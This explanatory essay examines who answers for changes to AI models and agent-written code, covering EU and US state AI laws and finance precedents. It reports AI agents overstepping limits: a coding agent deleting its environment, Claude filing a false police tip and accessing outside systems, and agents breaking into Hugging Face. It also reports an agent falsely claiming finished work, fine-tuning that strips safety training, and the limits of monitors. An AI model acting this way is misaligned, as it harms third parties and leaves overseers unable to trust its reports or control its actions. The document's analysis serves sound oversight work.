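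A customer who downloads the weights and runs them controls most of the ways the system can be changed, which makes it much easier to hold that customer to account. The weights still carry whatever the developer trained into them, including faults that nobody has found. Many customers instead rent the model from a host, which can compress the weights or change the serving software. In September 2025, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a tool to compare other companies' hosted copies of its Kimi K2 model with its own. Some copies made far more errors when calling outside software.

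### When the EU treats a modifier as the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its "provider," normally the developer. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of that, the Commission compares the computing power used for the modification with the amount used to train the original:

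modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the limit by modifying one of these other models has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

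Hardly any fine-tune comes close to using a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the answers to Perplexity's 40,000 prompts averaged 5,000 tokens each (an invented but generous figure), Perplexity trained on 200 million. Training takes roughly the same compute per token in both cases, so the fine-tune would have used about 0.0014% of the original compute. Perplexity would have needed about 25,000 times as much to reach a third, yet its fine-tune changed the model's answers about Chinese politics.

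Much smaller changes can matter more. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. A prompt edit involves no training, so it can never meet the test.

The Commission had reason to choose compute, which a company can calculate before starting work. A lower threshold might have imposed a developer's duties on thousands of small firms that make harmless adjustments. Compute also gives a fair rough idea of how capable a model has become, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the threshold.

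The Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, which does not depend on compute. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital's software firm could become the provider just by rewriting a general chatbot's prompt to turn it into a triage tool. A chatbot that only explains leaflets might not count as high-risk, even if one new line in its prompt led patients to stop taking their medicine.

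## When AI agents write and ship the changes

The engineer at the software firm may not have typed that new line herself, but instead given the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and then approved the result. Large technology companies now write much of their software this way. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it, according to Li and colleagues. The approval makes the engineer formally accountable, but her control depends on how much she had time to read and understand.

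### How much the agents do

In the filings for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July through September as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the November version of the filing.

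The 90% is a share of the code and the 45 is a ratio of volumes, so neither measures how useful the code is or who checked it. Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products, and that the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. If the filing also includes those, some of its 90% never reaches a customer.

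The ratio rose from eight to 45 in one quarter, though part of the jump may reflect a different way of counting. For the second quarter of 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the daily output of a "typical" engineer at eight times the 2024 level. "Typical" suggests an engineer in the middle of the range, whereas a few people who each run many agents can pull up an average. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, might be one of them. In January he wrote that he had shipped 22 changes the day before and 27 the day before that, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026).

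Anthropic also estimated that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

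Claude was therefore estimating its own share of the work, and its estimate could be too high or too low. Still, the same method gave very different results six months apart, so the increase is probably real. None of the work reached AL5, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

Whether an AI collaborates or leads matters for the person who signs off on its changes. Wheatley explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An engineer who collaborated with an agent probably chose the approach and knows which alternatives she rejected. If the agent led, she may have chosen only the goal. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy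 systems." That keeps the largest decisions with people, but a company makes many more small decisions than large ones.

### An hour of attention becomes 80 seconds

Suppose that in 2024 a reviewer spent an hour on a certain amount of code. If engineers review for as many hours as they did then, and each produces 45 times as much, the same amount of code now gets

3,600 seconds ÷ 45 = 80 seconds

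Hiring more engineers does not help, because the figure of 45 is already per engineer. At the spring's eightfold volume, the reviewer would have had seven and a half minutes.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Engineers who no longer write code can spend more time reading it, and they need not read all of it. If *h* is reviewing time as a multiple of the 2024 level, and *f* is the share of code that a person reads, then the attention for each piece a person does read is

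3,600 × *h* ÷ (45 × *f*) seconds

The values of *h* and *f* below are invented, since Anthropic's filing figures don't include the time its engineers spend on review.

| Reviewing time compared with 2024 | Share of code a person reads | Attention for what once got an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 80 seconds |
| Six times | All | 8 minutes |
| Same | One tenth | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| Six times | One tenth | 80 minutes |

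Under the assumptions in the bottom row, reviewers would read a tenth of the changes, more carefully than they did in 2024, and nobody would read the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how well the company chooses which changes to review.

There are good reasons not to read all the code that AI writes. An October 2025 post from Redwood Research argued that AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value, and guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written were less than twice as productive. Later evidence is roughly consistent with this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an outside assessment by METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If 45 times the code goes with twice the progress, a lot of the extra code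 probably matters little, although computing power also limits progress. Outsiders cannot check METR's finding closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

Low-value code can still be dangerous, though. A routine load-balancing change made Claude's answers worse in 2025, and a company sorting changes by apparent importance might well have put it in the nine tenths that nobody reads.

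Automated tests replace some of the reading. They are fast, don't get tired, and can catch an agent that wrongly reports success. In one experiment that Jarmak describes, four models attempted 50 coding tasks in 1,750 runs. One model submitted finished work every time, but an independent test found that it had solved the task only 44% of the time. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and several kinds of them missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful.

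AI reviewers can read as fast as agents write, and they may notice problems that no test covers, but they can judge only what they are given to read. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave the same record, a monitor that reads only that record cannot tell them apart, and that adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. Their example is a made-up reference in a research paper, which can look just like a real one until someone searches for it. Similarly, an AI reviewer that reads a new line in the hospital's chatbot about when to stop a medicine cannot tell from the line itself whether a doctor approved it.

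Figures from Anthropic suggest that people see little of this activity and now review mainly what other software has picked out for them. According to IT之家, one of the company's systems checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. If a person spent half an hour on each of those (an invented figure), the reviews would take 25 hours a week. Anthropic's figures cover agents' activity in general, so they don't measure how much code its engineers read.

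### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in automated systems can similarly end up protecting the technology. When such a system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

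One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Much of the early blame went to the operators in the control room, who had not realized a valve was stuck open. A light on their panel had gone out, which they took to mean the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

An engineer approving an agent's change can be in a similar position. She sees a summary the agent wrote and a green mark meaning the tests passed, but she cannot tell from the mark whether the tests covered the part that matters. If the change later causes an outage, investigators will find her name in the log, and with hindsight the fault may look easy to spot. She had the right to refuse the change, which is formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but 80 seconds is not enough time to find a reason to refuse.

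The agent cannot share the blame. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a human operator acts knowing she may lose her authority or her job over a bad decision. An agent has no career to lose, and when its developers retrain it or shut it off afterward, they are only repairing a machine. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around the agent, so any caution that comes from fearing those consequences has to be theirs.

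One reply is that this is nothing new, since nobody holds an autopilot accountable and the law deals with the manufacturer and the airline instead. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but he worries that a company's liability does little for safety if it only matters after an accident, so he thinks the company must turn it into controls that work before the agent acts. In particular, he thinks the process that proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. By that standard, an AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent would provide a weak second opinion, since it may well miss the same problems.

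Elish's crumple zone describes people whose blame exceeds their control, so anyone using the term first has to find out how much control the person had. It doesn't apply to approvers who have plenty of time to review a change but don't look at it, and they deserve the blame they get.

### What it takes for a human to be in control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted humans to stay in control but few had defined what that meant. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later built on their account.

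- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

DeBardeleben gives an example of how an agent can fail the tracking condition while doing as it was told. A scientist asks an agent to rescue a physics simulation that keeps crashing. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but the change might hide the physical error that caused the crash. The scientist wants a finished run so that she can learn something true from it, so an agent that made this change would be responding to her instruction but not to her reason for giving it.

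If she approves the change after a glance, tracing becomes doubtful as well, because she does not understand what the agent did. Having her name in the record is not enough to satisfy either condition.

A signature isn't necessary either, because tracing can lead to someone other than the last person to touch the change. A manager might study what could go wrong, decide that agents may ship certain low-risk changes unread, and accept the blame if something does go wrong. As long as the agents also behave as the company intends, the theory could count those changes as under human control. This standard is more realistic than expecting people to read every change carefully, and it puts responsibility on the person who decided how much review there would be. Seeing a slide about the agents' success rate should not be enough to qualify a manager, but the theory doesn't specify how much the manager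 must understand, which makes the standard easy to abuse.

It also matters when the human looks. Li and colleagues work out how many steps an agent can take between checks. If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and the company wants a stretch of work to be entirely right with probability at least τ, the longest stretch it can allow is

*L* = ln τ ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

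If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a company that wants at least a 50% chance of an error-free stretch can allow 13 steps between approvals. A company that wants 99% confidence can allow only ten, even if the agent gets 99.9% of steps right. These limits are strict because they don't account for agents correcting their own mistakes later, which they often do. But an agent cannot always restore a deleted database or recall a sent message, so a single approval at the end of a long task may come too late.

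### Amazon asks for senior signatures

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had called engineers in its retail business to a meeting about a run of outages. A briefing note for the meeting included "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

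Amazon disputed the connection with AI. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon is right, the reported rule would not have prevented most of these outages. It might have helped with the wiki, since an experienced engineer is more likely to know that a page is out of date. The best argument for the rule is that it gives the decision to someone better able to judge it, whereas a second signature from another junior engineer would mainly add another person to blame.

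The rule also leaves the reviewing to fewer people. Suppose only one engineer in five is senior enough to sign, and each spends as much time reviewing as before. At Anthropic's volumes, the 80 seconds would shrink to 16. Amazon has not reported volumes like that, and the delay may be partly intended, since juniors who have to wait for a signature may send fewer changes. But a senior engineer who signs dozens of changes a day without reading them could well become the crumple zone.

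An earlier outage is closer to Elish's cases. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business lost a cost-tracking service in one region for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

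Amazon may be right about the permissions, but calling the cause "user error" puts the focus on the engineer, when the company is responsible for how it sets up access and for giving staff an agent that could use it. Its remedy was better than that description. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which changes what the next engineer can do instead of relying on her to be more careful.

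### Anthropic's October disclosure

In Amazon's cases, an engineer was at least at the keyboard. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude had acted on real websites without anyone approving the particular action. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

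In one of them, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done no harm, though a more convincing one might have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

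Anthropic was responsible for the tip because its model sent it while working for the company. Anthropic could also have prevented the tip by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations earlier, as it did after the incidents. But for at least part of those two months, nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop or apologize for. The police could discard the tip, but they could not prevent the next one.

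No employee signed off on the tip, so no individual was close enough to become a crumple zone, and the company answered for it. Tracing leads back to whoever gave the agent live access to the internet. Whether anyone had meaningful control depends on whether that person understood that the agent might fill in a police form, and the suspension suggests the company was no longer confident that they had. DeBardeleben makes a similar point about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. No human directed each of their roughly 17,600 actions, but people had set the goal, loosened the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed. He thinks saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

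A more serious case took longer to come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the transcripts of the fourth, which had happened in January, and staff found them in August while preparing material to share with METR.

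The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and the company found it because it was preparing to show those records to someone else. This is a reason to have a forum in Bovens's sense, one that can ask for the records before anyone knows what is in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million, more than people could have read, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

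The October suspension of internet access applied to evaluations. The disclosure also covered Anthropic's internal use of Claude, where agents may need the internet to do their jobs. In that setting, the company still has to notice a bad action in time to stop it.

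## What the law asks of the person named, and what finance has learned

A company can name an accountable executive in its own policy, but it can rewrite that policy, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026. Laws are harder to change. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with its AI Act.

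None of the state laws requires a developer to name the person who approves a model or a change to it, but the EU code has developers assign responsibility for severe risks to particular executives and committees. Brokers and banks have worked under stricter rules of this kind for years, so finance offers the best available evidence on whether naming someone works.

### California, New York and Illinois

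The state laws share most of their text. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. On internal responsibility, the framework only has to describe how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices." A developer could meet this requirement with a committee, or with an officer whom nobody outside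 the company can identify.

The developer must also follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. OpenAI's security appendix calls for approval of every modification to systems that run its more dangerous models. If that appendix counts as part of its California framework, an unapproved prompt edit could break the law. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since they can't be fined under it for commitments they leave out.

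A developer must publish a new transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a model. The law leaves it to the developer to decide which modifications are substantial and to explain how it decides.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Prompts and filters do not appear in the definition.

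The law may do more for accountability by protecting employees. Large developers must give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must update them monthly on any investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except reports about themselves. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A product engineer who notices an unapproved prompt edit would usually not count as staff who manage these risks, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to her.

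New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a large developer to register with the state and list three contacts, whose only stated duty is to receive inquiries from the government. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Neither list has to identify who approves the developer's models. The state office that runs the register can add reporting requirements later, and might use that power to ask for that information.

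Under New York law, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version of the law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's.

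The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copied the 72-hour deadline, the contacts and the penalties, and added an audit. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

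The auditor has to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law. The word "empowerment" would allow an auditor to report that a safety officer has the title but no way to stop a release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects auditors to examine whether the designated personnel have the authority and resources to do their jobs. The firm also warns that few candidates will have both audit experience and expertise in AI safety.

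Even then, the report need not identify the executives, though the act does require a list of the people who carried out the audit and the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The audit also checks only certain duties, so if a developer's framework doesn't cover prompt edits, the auditor has little reason to look at them.

### The EU code's four roles

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. It applies to the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its drafters expected it to cover only about five to 15 companies. According to the European Commission (2026), most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

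Signatories must define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation." The code presumes that a developer has done so if it assigns four roles as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risk goes to the executives who run research or products, who pass parts of it down to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive who does not run research or products.
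- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The most useful choice is to assign ownership of the risk to the executives whose teams make the changes. A head of product who owns the risk cannot leave it to a safety officer with no control over the product. The board must also monitor whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money and computing power, and enough "access to information and knowledge." This requirement is much like Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

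The code refers to roles and does not require companies to publish names. But the developer must describe in its framework how it allocates responsibility. It must also give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, so the regulator knows where to start asking questions.

Later changes get closer attention than under the state laws. A developer's report on its model must include the system prompt and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, such as further training that changes the model's "propensities," or tendencies. When a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally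 send an update every six months even if nothing has triggered one.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. Developers have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm, including harm to mental health and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

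The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The largest possible fine is

the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas California's maximum for one violation is $1 million regardless of the developer's size. In all four regimes, the penalty falls on the company.

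| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Enforcement of the underlying Act since August 2026 |
| Who must be named | Nobody | Three contacts for inquiries | Three contacts; auditors assess the powers of senior staff | Executives and committees assigned to four roles |
| Changes after release | New report for a "substantially modified" model | Same | Same | Risk assessment before release, if a deliberate change undermines the case for accepting the risk |
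| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Would these rules have reached Grok and GPT-4o?

None of these rules were in force in May 2025, when an edit to Grok's prompt made it talk about "white genocide". Even if they had been, the state laws would probably not have applied, because the edit didn't change the model's weights, nobody died, and there was no catastrophic risk. xAI could have broken the law by failing to follow its own framework, but only if that framework had covered the review of ordinary prompt edits.

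The EU code might have let a regulator intervene, assuming xAI had signed it and Grok's model was advanced enough. xAI's report would have included Grok's system prompt. The edit would have required a new assessment only if it undermined the case for accepting a systemic risk. The closest such risk is "harmful manipulation," which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. Inserting a conspiracy theory into answers about baseball is a crude form of that. xAI would also have had to consider whether Grok's replies, including one that cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, breached EU law on fundamental rights and, if they did, report them within 15 days.

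Neither rule would have stopped someone who was already evading xAI's review process. Afterward, though, xAI would have had to answer to what Bovens calls a forum. The company's public statement named nobody, but the AI Office can demand documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that companies face fines for incomplete or misleading replies.

The GPT-4o update is a closer fit, because OpenAI deliberately retrained the model and its tendencies changed. California's law would have applied only if GPT-4o had used enough computing power, a figure OpenAI has not published, and OpenAI had considered the update a substantial modification. The resulting transparency report would have listed the model's languages, uses and restrictions, and summarized any assessment of catastrophic risk, but it would not have had to mention flattery.

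Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to assess the update before release if the update materially weakened the case for accepting a systemic risk. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it would have had little reason to think the rule applied. A duty to report serious harm to mental health might have helped later, if OpenAI had learned that the flattery had caused a user such harm. The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, but OpenAI was already doing that and noticed the problem within days.

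### Knight Capital's missing server

Regulators of stock trading have more experience with small software changes that do sudden damage. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, describes in detail what happened at Knight in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, one of the router's functions, used a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power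 Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Beginning on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

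When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with billions of dollars in stock positions it had not meant to take.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, and it kept trading while its technology staff looked for the cause. They removed the new code from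 the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers too.

The SEC's market access rule required Knight's chief executive to review the firm's risk controls every year and certify that they complied with the rule. Knight had a certificate for 2012, but the SEC found it defective because it did not certify that the controls complied. The SEC did not accuse the chief executive of lying, and its order targeted only the company. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) said was its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

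A proper certificate might have helped. To sign one honestly, the chief executive would have had to ask how each group released its code. Someone should then have told him that the router's staff had no written procedure, although other groups at Knight did. But he might instead have signed after accepting a general assurance that everything was fine.

Unlike the AI laws, the market access rule makes a particular person certify the controls, which a busy executive can realistically do, rather than each change. It also let the SEC treat poor control over software releases as a violation in itself, including the failure to prevent "the activation of code no longer intended for use." xAI's July 2025 update, which brought back discarded instructions, was a similar failure, but none of the state AI laws contains a comparable duty.

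### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain applies personal responsibility to a much wider range of decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with what is now the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

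Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they answer for. Larger firms also keep a responsibilities map showing how these statements fit together and who reports to whom, which makes it easier to spot a task with no owner. Such a map would have been useful at X, where safety staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact about Grok's images.

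The duty of responsibility makes these documents count. A regulator can penalize a senior manager if three things are true:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that plan before it took effect. The regulator now has to prove that a manager failed to take them. A manager can delegate the work and still comply with the rule if she chooses competent people, gives them clear limits and checks what they do.

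The case closest to AI concerns a software migration. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. A separate company in the same banking group had run the new system, and the PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure this supplier was ready. It expected him to test the supplier's assurances even though he could not run its operations himself. His position was much like that of the medical director with the patient chatbot, who answers for a system that other companies can change.

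The regulators have rarely fined senior managers. In the best-known early case, in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The low number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find the third condition hard to prove.

Evidence about the regime's wider effects is mostly opinion. In an evaluation the PRA published in 2020, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behavior. But they were answering their own regulator, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR* (2026) reports industry feedback from the latest review that the regime is broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome to administer. This is slightly better evidence than the survey, because firms asking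 for lighter rules had little reason to praise the existing ones, but neither source measures whether fewer things went wrong.

The government is now trying to make the regime less burdensome. On April 22, 2026, the regulators issued a first set of reforms, which the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) describes as targeted measures to reduce unnecessary burdens. These changed the rules on criminal record checks, references, and the statements and maps. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and both regulators want to cut the overall burden by half while keeping "robust individual accountability." The rest of that cut needs legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) expects that legislation to remove the certification part of the regime from statute. Certification requires firms to check every year that certain staff below senior management are fit for their jobs.

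These reforms keep personal responsibility for senior managers. Regulators seem to consider it the valuable part of the regime and to find the yearly checks on the many staff below them expensive. An AI company copying the regime could reasonably begin with a few executives and a map of who is responsible for what, without yearly certification of every engineer who can edit a prompt.

### Does personal liability make people look?

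Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why a personal fine might work, and why a very large one might not. Take the earlier example, with *B* = 100 for the boss's own favorite project, α*B* = 70 for one she approves unread, and a chance *e* = 0.9 that her subordinate has one to recommend. Now suppose that each project she approves unread has a chance *q* of causing a breach, for which she personally pays a fine *F*. If she informs herself first, she avoids the breach. Being informed is then worth

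*B* − *e*(α*B* − *qF*)

With no fine, this comes to 37. With *q* at one in a hundred and a fine of 3,000, it rises to 64, so she has a much stronger reason to find out what she is signing. At a fine of 7,000 it reaches 100, and an unread approval is worth nothing to her. Above that level she refuses everything she has not examined, and a larger fine gives her no further reason to investigate. (The numbers are invented.)

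A moderate fine makes the boss more attentive, as supporters of personal liability want, but a severe one leads her to block useful work, including repairs. She might, for example, delay a change to a chatbot's prompt that would stop it from flattering people, because she hasn't had time to test it. The calculation also assumes that she can learn more if she tries, which she can't if a thousand changes reach her each month and she has time for only two.

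The reasonable-steps test partly solves this problem. An executive can protect herself by setting good limits and checking a sample of changes instead of reading every one, but she has to prove she did so, usually with a document. Critics of personal liability predict that managers will collect signed assurances from their subordinates, who will collect them from their own subordinates, without anyone examining the system. Knight's 2012 certificate was this sort of paperwork. Whether a regulator can prevent this habit depends on what it accepts as a reasonable step. Evidence that someone tried to push an unapproved change and failed should count for more than minutes of a meeting about release procedures.

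Liability can also create scapegoats. A company could name a safety officer, give her no power over releases and present her to the regulator as the person responsible when something goes wrong. This would give Elish's moral crumple zone a legal basis. The British test gives her some defense, because a regulator can expect her to do only what someone in her position could. It also gives her a reason to ask in writing for more authority. If the board refuses, her letter helps her defense and makes the directors' position worse.

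Some people will refuse the job. Few candidates are qualified to lead AI safety work, and the risk of a personal fine makes the post less attractive. Regulatory approval also takes time. The FCA decided 99.7% of applications within its three-month limit in its latest figures, but an AI company can release two major models less than three months apart. Refusals are a weaker objection when candidates refuse because the post carries responsibility without control. A candidate who turns down the job because she could not stop a release has identified that problem before an accident, and the company can still fix it by giving her that power.

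## Checks that tie the power to change a model to the duty to answer for it

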